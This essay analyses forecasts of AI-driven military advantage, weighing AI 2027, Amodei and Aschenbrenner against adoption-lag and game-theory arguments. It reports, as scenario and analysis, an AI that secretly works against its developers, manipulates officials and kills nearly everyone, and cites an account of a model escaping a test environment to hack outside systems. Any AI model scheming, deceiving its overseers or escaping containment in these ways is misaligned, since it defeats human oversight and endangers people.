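The forecast depends mainly on the multiplier for AI research speed rising from 4 to 50 in six months. For this to happen, AIs must acquire "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 is weak at this because feedback on such judgements comes slowly and there is little data to learn from. OpenBrain's automated coders then build training exercises to teach this skill, and by September each copy of Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human. This might happen, but AI 2027 supports its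 prediction of automated coders much better than its prediction that their exercises will work.

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to 2026 than after it. In its scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within 2027. The paper considers it plausible that this could happen up to five times faster or slower, and at the slow end it would take about five years.

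### From research to strategy and weapons

The third step, copying, needs the least argument because computers already run many copies of one AI at once, and whoever has enough chips to train a system can use them afterwards to run it. Amodei expects that the chips used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks, with every tool available to a person working from a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

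Amodei imagines 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours, and asks what a national security adviser should make of them. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had an equivalent, he thinks that country would constantly outsmart the others, as humans would outsmart mice in a war.

Amodei describes how the geniuses could help a government seize power. They could design and help produce millions or billions of armed drones, with a powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful one coordinating them around the world. They could break into computer systems to spy on people, and produce propaganda tailored to each person. They could also serve as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who isolated Austria and then France before fighting them. This adviser would work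 out how best to use all of these, and would probably find strategies Amodei has not thought of. Diplomacy, military strategy, weapons research and economic policy would all improve at the same time.

Amodei's claim about the virtual Bismarck is fairly modest. He says AI would probably make strategy "substantially" more effective, which could be true of any very good adviser. The comparison with mice is a much stronger claim, because it assumes a gap in ability as wide as the one between people and mice. Amodei gives evidence that AI is improving quickly at mathematics and programming, but none specifically about strategy. He argues that if the trend continues, AI will soon be better than people at essentially everything.

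*AI 2027* has the same gap. Its military story begins with hacking in February 2027, when Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. The Pentagon sees this as a critical advantage. By 2028, Agent-5 is designing undersea drones to follow enemy submarines and attack them all at the same moment. The scenario mentions Agent-5's ability as a strategist only in a footnote, where it is by far the best strategist the United States has in every wargame.

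Skill at AI research extends more plausibly to hacking than to strategy. Both AI research and hacking involve code, and a system can attempt the same break-in thousands of times and learn from each failure. Strategy lacks this quick, repeatable feedback, even more than research taste does. A government may wait years to learn whether its plan was good, and no two wars are alike. An AI could still become a superb strategist by reading history and reasoning well, as people do, but the feedback loop that makes it a superb programmer does not guarantee this.

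### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose two companies automate AI research two months apart, and automation makes progress fifty times faster. In those two months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 100 months at the old pace, or more than eight years. In *AI 2027*, China's leading company is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. AI has made its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain, so the Chinese company falls further behind every day even though both are progressing faster than ever.

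China is that close only because its spies stole Agent-2 in February. AI systems are easy to copy, which helps thieves as much as owners, and Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. Competition at home could also shorten the lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind it, because by then no single company dominated the real race. At Agent-4's speed, a month still equals four years of ordinary progress, but the leader would have very little time to use that advantage.

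The lead in AI must then become a military lead. Aschenbrenner's main evidence, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in under a decade. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

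The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead is worth once an army has it in the field. The coalition's guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights had left the laboratory years earlier, and factories had built them and crews had trained with them. Designs alone would not have beaten Iraq. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten the time between invention and deployment, though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much various "frictions" would slow things down.

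He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei says only that nuclear deterrence might fail and that countermeasures would need comparably powerful AI. Neither shows that any of these weapons would work.

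*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, starts from a simpler comparison. If America had nuclear weapons and was willing to use them, and Russia had none, America would always win. America's nuclear monopoly in the 1940s showed how much that willingness matters.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In the scenario "AI 2027", researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain find signs in September 2027 that their AI system, Agent-4, is working against them. The following month, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it, and the scenario splits into two endings, one for each outcome of the vote.

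In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and persuades the military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace treaty that puts a single new AI in charge on both sides. The new AI is secretly loyal to the AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

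In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. The US government gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain builds AIs whose reasoning people can read, and in April 2028 it reaches superintelligence with a system that does what its owners want. China's AI secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the United States. In about 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup, helped by drones, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

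America and China never go to war in either ending of *AI 2027*. The AIs get their way by advising leaders, running factories, sabotaging computers and bargaining with each other. Their drones and missiles serve mostly as threats until the final massacre in the race ending. The forecast is therefore detailed about AI as a statesman and industrial planner, but it has almost nothing on how an AI would conduct a military campaign against a capable enemy.

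### How the forecasts have moved

*AI 2027* was written with the goal of "predictive accuracy", though it was presented as one of many possible futures. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview from July 2026, report that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. The scenario reached roughly that point in September 2027, about fifteen months earlier. Since the scenario came out in April 2025, fifteen months before the interview, the milestone was about 29 months away on both dates. One comparison proves little, especially as a scenario's date is not the same thing as a personal median, but a few more like it would be a bad sign for the forecast.

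The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a much larger change in its forecast. It proposes that the United States and China make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of slower and more open research. The group puts the chance of this or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent. In Axios' *First look*, co-author Thomas Larsen says the world is still on track for a "really scary status quo". The group chose 2040 because it thinks superintelligence will otherwise come much too soon.

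Amodei's dates are similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his strong belief that the country of geniuses will arrive within a year or two. Amodei is more cautious in his January 2026 essay, where he gives a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, and warns that AI may not advance nearly so fast. Such expectations also come from outside AI companies. Zweibelson, writing for a military press, expects AGI in a decade or sooner.

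### Why adoption lag barely appears

In the enabler model, a new technology is something people must learn to use, as factory owners did with electric motors. In the strategic-actor model, the technology is a worker that can do much of the learning and rearranging itself. An AI better than any human engineer could have redesigned the owners' factories, ordered the parts and explained to each employee what to do.

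*AI 2027* describes AIs directing a rapid conversion of American car factories to robot production. America builds about a million cars a month, and the paper estimates that a tenth of its car factories, once converted, could produce perhaps 100,000 robots a month. It expects this conversion to be faster than any in history. AIs would watch every factory worker through a camera, tell them exactly where each part goes, and stay on the phone with every supplier. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by then, could buy the factories with a small fraction of its shares.

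AI similarly reduces the amount of training needed. Aschenbrenner points out that the owner of an AI researcher has to train only one and can then copy it, whereas an army had to train each of its electricians.

Some military effects might require little adoption. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking them before anyone had deployed the systems widely. A small team could attempt this without retraining soldiers or changing doctrine, because the enemy has already networked its own computers. If it worked, it would give critics of Narayanan and Kapoor an example of an important effect that does not depend on diffusion.

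These forecasts allow for some delay. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon starts buying OpenBrain's services in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. Aschenbrenner expects robotics to cause a delay of a few years at most, and regulation to hold back civilian uses such as law and medicine. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, but it also recommends removing bureaucracy that makes advanced AI hard to use in government. That advice would be unnecessary if superhuman AI could overcome any bureaucratic obstacle by itself.

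Kokotajlo goes furthest towards the enabler model. In the 2026 interview he says society will change much more slowly than AI, because people still think at human speed, though AI assistants will help them keep up. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, he also holds that if AI stopped improving today, it would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. So he too expects change to take decades if AI stays the same, and his forecasts of faster change depend on AI becoming good enough to take over the work of adoption.

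Governments would still have to allow this, and in these forecasts fear of a rival removes most of the political resistance. Aschenbrenner thinks competition might force governments to drop barriers to military production, and in *AI 2027* American commanders take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort because they believe China is about to overtake them. This is an assumption about how governments will behave, and the early record on such assumptions is not encouraging. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts have turned out, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten its control of AI as the stakes became clear, but it loosened its export controls instead.

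## A worked forecast under both models

Suppose that one state gains a superhuman AI in year 0 and an equally strong rival gets an equivalent system in year 1. Each model can turn this scenario into a military forecast with a few lines of arithmetic. All the numbers are illustrative, and they help show which inputs the forecast depends on.

### The enabler model: an adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and levels off at the end. Let A(t) be the share of suitable military tasks in which an armed force routinely uses the new AI in year *t*:

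A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the year adoption reaches 50 per cent, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of tasks done with the AI to tasks done without it grows by a factor of exp(*k*) each year. This ratio is 1 to 9 at 10 per cent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, so it has to grow 81-fold. That takes ln(81)/*k*, or about 4.39/*k*, years. With an illustrative *k* of 0.3, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 14.6 years.

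To estimate the military effect, suppose both states already use older AI in 10 per cent of suitable tasks and can immediately replace it with the new system. Suppose also that using the new system in every suitable task would double a force's effectiveness, and that the gain is proportional to adoption.

| Year (all figures illustrative) | Leader's adoption | Rival's adoption | Leader's edge in effectiveness |
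|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | None | 10% |
| Just before 1 | 13% | None | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| 10 | 69% | 62% | 4% |
| 15 | 91% | 88% | 1% |

By year 15 both forces are nearly twice as effective as they were, but the balance between them has hardly moved. A difference in *k* would matter much more than the one-year lead. If the rival reorganised half as fast, with a *k* of 0.15, the leader's edge in year 10 would be 30 per cent instead of 4. Writers who hold the enabler model therefore focus far more on which armed force adopts AI well than on which gets it first.

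A better AI raises the ceiling, meaning the gain from full adoption. If full adoption quadrupled effectiveness instead of doubling it, the leader would still need 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, because the ceiling does not appear in the formula for A(t). Adoption finishes sooner only if the AI also raises *k*, for instance by cleaning up an army's data and training its staff. Doubling *k* to 0.6 would halve the time to 7.3 years, and going from 10 to 90 per cent within the leader's one year alone would require a *k* of 4.39.

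A higher ceiling does, however, bring forward the date of any fixed gain. The leader becomes 50 per cent more effective in year 7 with the lower ceiling and just before year 2 with the higher one. If full adoption made a force nearly nine times as effective, the leader would double its effectiveness within its first year, at only 13 per cent adoption. The enabler model can therefore forecast a sudden change if the ceiling is assumed to be extremely high, even if armies adopt AI no faster than usual.

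### The strategic-actor model: conversion time

In the strategic-actor model, the leader sets its AI to work on something that would defeat the rival outright, such as a new weapon. The lead is decisive only if it is longer than the conversion time. With a one-year lead and a conversion time of four years, the leader would probably still field its weapon a year before a rival on the same path, which would be a useful advantage. But for three of those four years the rival would have an equally capable AI, which it could use to find a countermeasure or steal the design. Even if the leader finished before the rival caught up, the weapon might not work, or it might leave the rival's nuclear forces intact.

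Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of conversion time. It dates from 1967 and originally described how much faster a computer program runs on many processors when some of its steps have to happen one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work, with AI agents in place of the processors. For a programme that normally takes T₀ years, the new duration is:

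T = T₀((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work, measured in time, that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes it. The rest of the work takes as long as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from computer hardware design. If engineers spend 20 per cent of a project's time generating a design, and AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even an AI that generated designs instantly would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

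For a weapons programme that normally takes ten years, the formula gives these conversion times:

| Share AI can speed up (illustrative) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | No limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6 | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4.0 years |
| *p* = 0.9 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |
| *p* = 0.95 | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

With *s* at 100, the leader gets the weapon three years after its lead in AI ends if *p* is 0.6. If *p* is 0.95, it has about five months with both the weapon and the only superhuman AI. To get the weapon before its lead ends, the leader needs a *p* above about 0.91. Below that value, making the AI cleverer hardly helps. At a *p* of 0.6, an AI that worked a thousand times faster than people instead of a hundred would save less than three weeks. At a speed-up of ten, even with a *p* of 1, the leader would get the weapon only as its one-year lead ended.

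The ten-year starting point is plausible. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, reports that the Pentagon's major weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Using 12 years instead of ten would change the two main results only to 4.9 and 0.7 years.

The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that engineers can shorten a project by checking one part of a design while generating another. Overlapping steps has its own risks in heavy industry. The first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, and its builders hope to make up part of the delay by moving its major sections to one shipyard. GAO warns that the plan may require work out of sequence, which can itself cause long delays because workers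 have little room to move as the hull fills.

The other is that a state can use faster workers to do more, rather than to finish one thing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites this point, known as Gustafson's law, as the usual reply to Amdahl's law. A leader with a conversion time of four years might end those years with twenty new weapons instead of one. The rival would have had three years to prepare with its own AI, but it would have much more to prepare for. A calculation for a single programme leaves out this advantage.

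### What could inform *k* and *p*

Someone who accepted both formulas could still forecast either 15 years or seven months, depending on the values of *k* and *p*. Much of the dispute over the two models is therefore about these values. There is some evidence on each, though none from a superhuman AI.

For *k*, one can work backwards from past changes. Ding and Dafoe give figures for factory electrification in Germany as well as the United States, and CSBA's *Beyond Precision*, a study of American munitions by a Washington defence think tank, has a military example. The bombs and missiles that American forces used in the Gulf War of 1991 were 7.6 per cent guided. In the invasion of Iraq in 2003 they were 68 per cent guided. Fitting a logistic curve through the first and last figure of each series, and through the doubling of AI use among American employees, gives:

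| Change | Period | Implied *k* | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of power in German factories, 20% to 76% | 1907–33 | 0.10 | 45 |
| Electric motors' share of power in American factories, 5% to 55% | 1899–1919 | 0.16 | 28 |
| Guided share of American munitions, 7.6% to 68% | 1991–2003 | 0.27 | 16 |
| American employees who use AI at work, 20% to 40% | Two recent years | 0.49 | 9 |

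If the US Navy's fifteen years with radio took it from 10 to 90 per cent, they would fit a *k* of about 0.29. The illustrative value of 0.3 is therefore in line with the two military cases, but this is weak support because two cases are too few to test the curve.

In the munitions series, the estimate of *k* depends heavily on which years are used. The guided share rose from 29 per cent in the Kosovo campaign of 1999 to 69 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001, which implies a *k* of 0.85. The change from 1991 to 1999 implies 0.20. Supply seems to explain part of the jump. The cheap satellite-guided bomb kit that American forces came to rely on was still in early production during the Kosovo campaign, and crews dropped unguided bombs when stocks of guided weapons ran out. In Afghanistan, according to CSBA, they used the kits so quickly that the Pentagon hurriedly paid for another production line.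 The series also starts in 1991, so it omits the roughly two decades between guided bombs proving effective in Vietnam and the Gulf War.

The employees' figure is the most recent but the least related to war, and it counts individual users rather than reorganised offices. A yearly count of the planning, supply and intelligence tasks in which an armed force routinely uses AI would be better evidence on *k*. If the count rose faster after each new AI model, that would suggest better AI raises *k* as well as the ceiling.

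The schedules of real weapons programmes are the obvious basis for estimating *p*, and GAO's audit has evidence on both sides. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, and of eight now on the route, seven still have technologies that need more development. Capable AI researchers could plausibly shorten that kind of delay. But American shipyards build about one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, because suppliers deliver late and experienced workers are scarce. An AI could improve the schedules and train new welders, but the shipyards would still need people to do the welding.

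Biomedical research offers a more systematic estimate. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews published speed-ups and concludes that current AI could make research about twice as fast. It suggests that future AI could make thinking tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster, though biology, shared equipment and human oversight may keep the real gains far lower. The eight senior researchers consulted for the paper doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools to be a critical bottleneck, which is also the enabler model's argument.

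These estimates are a reason to split *p* into thinking and physical work. Suppose a ten-year weapons programme consists of six years of thinking, three and a half years of physical work and half a year that nothing can shorten. With the speed-ups of 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work, it would take 0.7 years. But one robotic chemistry system in the review was only 1.7 times faster than manual work. If physical work sped up by only that much, the programme would take 2.6 years, even with the same speed-up for thinking. A *p* of 0.95 therefore depends on assumptions about robots and factories as well as about intelligence.

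Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction about research. More computing power can supply more artificial researchers, but they must still run experiments and collect data, and how much computing power helps with those depends on the field. There is probably no single value of *p* for the military. A software weapon might need almost no physical work, so its *p* could be close to 1, while a new class of ship would be near the other extreme.

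Conversion time may also include a delay before any of this work begins. Pruet and colleagues propose that governments measure "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between deciding to put a country's computers to a national purpose and having them available. A state whose superhuman AI belonged to a private company with a billion customers might lose a good part of its one-year lead to this delay.

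### OpenAI's submarine example

In an example from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The example shows how much depends on which steps a speed-up covers. Each year after 2030 brings ten years of ordinary progress, so by 2040 the field has reached the level it would otherwise have reached in 2130. That is 46 years beyond 2084, the year through which GAO reports that Columbia-class submarines should remain in service. Researchers would pass the 2084 level in the middle of 2035, when the first boat, which should be ready for operations in October 2030, would be less than five years into its service.

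Pruet and colleagues chose undersea sensing partly because researchers have long tried to use AI to detect the slight disturbance that a submarine's metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and to combine it with other signals. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances but need extreme cold. AI is also beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

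Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who aims to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, again a factor of ten. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI might slow science down if it made good predictions from wrong theories and so kept researchers attached to them. Pruet and colleagues conclude that very few measurements exist and that nobody can yet project the effect.

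Pruet and colleagues apply the factor to progress in "undersea sensing technology", but the fifty-year comparison is about "the state of science", so their arithmetic covers what researchers know. Before a new sensor can endanger a submarine, a navy has to test the design against real submarines in different seas and seasons, manufacture it in quantity, install it and train people to interpret what it detects.

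Suppose that these later steps normally take ten years: three for testing, five for production and two for deployment. These figures are illustrative, too. Without AI, the sensors at sea in 2084 would then use the science of 2074, and that is roughly the threat the Columbia class has to survive at the end of its life. The date on which it would face such sensors depends on what AI speeds up:

| What AI speeds up tenfold from 2030 (illustrative) | Researchers reach the 2074 level | Sensors using it are at sea |
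|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2074 | 2084 |
| Research only | 2034 | 2044 |
| Research, testing, production and deployment | 2034 | 2035 |

If testing, production and deployment kept their normal pace, the threat would arrive nine years later than if AI sped up everything. In 2040, when the laboratories would be a century ahead, the newest sensors at sea would still use the science of 2030. But the threat would arrive forty years early, when the last Columbia-class boats had most of their service ahead of them. Ordinary procurement would only delay the problem, unless the same burst of research also produced better ways to hide submarines.

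The US Navy's next submarine-hunting ship suggests that ten years is not an excessive allowance. The Explorer class will tow long arrays of underwater microphones, much as the ships it replaces do. According to GAO, the Navy's 2026 budget request put delivery of the first ship in July 2031, four years later than the previous plan, and allowed 48 months for construction alone. The shipbuilder has to expand its workforce by more than half by 2028. But some of the delay comes from design work. In January 2026 the functional design was only about 20 per cent complete, weight growth had been the main obstacle, and the programme was short of engineers. A superhuman naval architect might well have saved a year or two before construction began.

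Some advances would skip most of these steps. A better program for analysing sounds from existing arrays could reach the fleet as a software update, perhaps within months of its invention. If such a program were enough to find submarines, *p* would be close to 1 and a one-year lead could matter a great deal. A network of superconducting sensors spread across an ocean, however, would need new factories and ships. The tenfold figure does not distinguish between these cases, and nobody knows which kind of advance, if either, would make submarines easy to find.

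In the research-only case, a one-year lead in AI would not be decisive. The leader would have its sensors at sea in 2044 and the rival in 2045, after both had spent more than a decade looking for countermeasures. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. Slow development and deployment would provide that time, but a government that wrongly believed its rival could turn a breakthrough into working sensors within months might attack anyway.

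## How much a superhuman planner would add in war

A state with a superhuman AI could use it to make better plans for its existing ships, aircraft and soldiers before any new weapon was ready. Zweibelson's ten thousand digital copies of Clausewitz, for example, could start planning immediately. Their plans would help only as much as better thinking can affect the outcome of a war, and people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how much that is.

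*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) makes the most direct case that planning skill would be worth less than most people expect. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes no view on whether AGI is coming. He grants that it would make better and faster decisions than people do, but argues that an enemy can limit both advantages by adapting.

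### Opponents who randomise

In any contest, people learn to avoid being predictable. A goalkeeper who always dives left will let in a lot of penalties, so good goalkeepers vary which way they dive. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player gives each option a probability and picks one at random using those probabilities.

Weisiger's main historical example, the German invasion of France in 1940, can illustrate the idea. Germany could make its main attack in the north, through the Low Countries, or further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The French and British could place their reserve to meet either attack. Suppose that Germany's chances of a breakthrough were as follows (the figures are invented):

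| | Allied reserve in the north | Allied reserve behind the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks in the north | 20% | 60% |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 80% | 20% |

If the Allies always send their reserve north, Germany attacks through the Ardennes and breaks through 80 per cent of the time. If the Allies instead choose at random, sending the reserve north with probability *q*, an attack in the north succeeds with probability 0.2*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), and an attack through the Ardennes with probability 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.4, Germany breaks through 44 per cent of the time wherever it attacks, so a perfect planner would do no better than a general who tossed a coin.

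Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. In 1940, German deception drew large Allied forces into the Low Countries, and the attack through the Ardennes succeeded. But if the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and moved those forces south, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have found the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still have failed.

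The mathematics is correct, but the Allies would have to place the reserve truly at random, and few generals would want to tell a minister they had done so. If habit led them to send it north 70 per cent of the time, an attack through the Ardennes would succeed 62 per cent of the time.

Commanders who randomise must also know the true odds. French commanders underestimated how quickly tanks could cross the Ardennes. Suppose they had put Germany's chance of success there at 30 per cent with the reserve in the north, when it was really 80. They would have calculated that sending the reserve north 80 per cent of the time would hold Germany to a 28 per cent chance. The real figure would have been 68 per cent. Even if the French had randomised flawlessly, a German planner who knew the ground better would have gained 24 percentage points over what Germany could have achieved had the French known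 the true odds. Weisiger's limit therefore applies to outguessing an enemy, but not to understanding the terrain, the weapons or the enemy's supplies better than the enemy does.

Poker suggests how much a better understanding of the odds can help. Good players randomise their bluffs and luck decides many hands, yet in 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. A small edge was enough over that many hands. A campaign also contains many separate fights. If better planning raised one side's chance of winning each fight from 50 to 55 per cent, and the fights were independent, that side would have about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 fights.

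Real battles affect one another, and one encirclement can decide a war. Weisiger's argument is strongest for wars that depend on one or two major decisions, as in 1940. It is weaker for long wars of many small decisions, although a long war gives the other side more time to learn.

He adds that current AI solves hard problems but sometimes fails at basic reasoning, so a military AGI would probably have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find, especially while the system was new. This is a good reason for caution about the first systems, but it applies less to a planner that could reliably beat large teams of experts.

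### Moves outside the game

The table also assumes that both sides know every option. Suppose a superhuman planner found another way to attack that had a 70 per cent chance of success wherever the Allies put their reserve. Germany would use it every time, and randomising would not help the Allies until they found a counter. On this view, a superior planner's main advantage is finding new ways to attack faster than its enemy can counter them.

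People often cite AlphaGo as evidence that such options exist. According to an article in War on the Rocks, one of its moves so stunned the Go champion Lee Sedol that he got up and left the room. The move shows that thousands of years of expert play can leave good ideas undiscovered. But Go has fixed rules, so AlphaGo could practise against itself on an enormous scale. War has few rules, which leaves more room for surprising moves but also means nobody can practise the real thing millions of times. A planner might produce many strange ideas and have no easy way to tell which would work brilliantly and which would be disastrous.

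New options may also help the leader's opponent. Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, observes that computers have helped the player with the weaker starting position. In the full article in War on the Rocks, the American player Fabiano Caruana explains that computer analysis has revealed playable moves for Black that were once thought dubious. A weak army has to search harder for good options than a strong army, whose good options are often fairly obvious. If both sides had good planning tools, the weaker one might gain more, which would be unwelcome to the United States. The article also raises the possibility that perfect play, which may lead to a draw in chess, might lead to victory in war.

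Some of the most valuable new moves would require new equipment, such as the undersea sensors in OpenAI's example. Until that equipment was available, a planner would have fewer of these moves to choose from.

### Prepared defences and countermeasures

Even a planner who knows exactly where the enemy is may not be able to break through without heavy losses. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place. A competent defender spreads out, hides, combines different kinds of weapon and gives up ground to gain time. In Weisiger's words, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AGI that could simulate the battle accurately might find the route with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose troops and equipment taking it.

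This is right, but better planning could still cause a war by lowering expected losses, even if no defence had become easy to beat. A government that would refuse to lose 50,000 soldiers for a province might accept losing 15,000.

Weisiger takes speed more seriously than cleverness. He accepts that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed might overwhelm local defences, and that constant surveillance might make the battlefield transparent, so that attacks on prepared positions became practical again. But he argues that the other side would respond, as both armies in Ukraine have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to provoke a similar response. He points to the fibre-optic cables that now lie across Ukrainian fields, left by drones that pilots steer by wire so that jamming cannot interrupt the signal.

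Amodei answers that countermeasures will need comparably powerful AI. If he is right, a country without such AI will be unable to keep up the usual cycle of innovation and response. The war in Ukraine cannot settle the question, because it shows only how quickly human engineers of about equal skill respond to each other.

Anti-drone nets are a problem for Amodei's claim because anyone can put them up. Physical countermeasures often work because of their material, however clever the attacker is. But if a controller changed a drone swarm's tactics every hour, the swarm would soon find gaps in the nets, and human staff would struggle to keep up.

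His argument is stronger for cyber conflict, where the defender has to find the flaws in its own software before the attacker does. Weisiger agrees that this is where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because states have already protected their critical systems against human hackers and no attacker has a reliable way across an air gap (the physical separation of a computer from outside networks). He also notes that Russia has not disabled Ukraine, despite having every reason to use all its cyber weapons.

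The word "reliable" matters here because security barriers have sometimes failed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap, probably on a USB drive. More recently, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure test environment and hacked into outside systems without its handlers' knowledge. Neither case comes close to disarming a country, but both suggest that Weisiger should not rely much on barriers that people designed to stop other people.

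Lohn's September 2026 report for CSET, *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, takes a position between Weisiger and Amodei. It compares kinds of advantage using examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some contests, but he thinks bottlenecks outside AI and enemy countermeasures will limit the number, and that one side's lead may be too small and brief to decide many.

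### RAND's four competitions

Weisiger's short essay covers a whole war. In a longer RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) break war down into "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They assess how the balance in each would shift if AI removed human intelligence as a constraint, and they call their assessment preliminary.

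Their numerical example, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, sets 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. It uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Let *F* and *D* be the numbers of fighters and drones, and suppose each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does. Then:

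d*D*/d*t* = −9*F* and d*F*/d*t* = −*D*

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time, and integrating the result shows that 9*F*² − *D*² stays constant throughout the battle. At the start, 9*F*² is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and *D*² is 950², or 902,500. The drones therefore win, with about √(902,500 − 810,000), or 304, left.

The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. A threefold advantage in numbers would have cancelled it. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated rival. That may be true of human designers. The lopsided losses in the Gulf War show that a technological gap of decades can be worth far more, though Iraq was hardly a sophisticated rival.

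In the model, 300 fighters destroy 646 drones, or about two for each fighter lost, because each fighter faces several drones at once. ScienceBlog's description of the fighters as killing nine drones for every fighter lost cannot match the model, because at that rate they could destroy 2,700.

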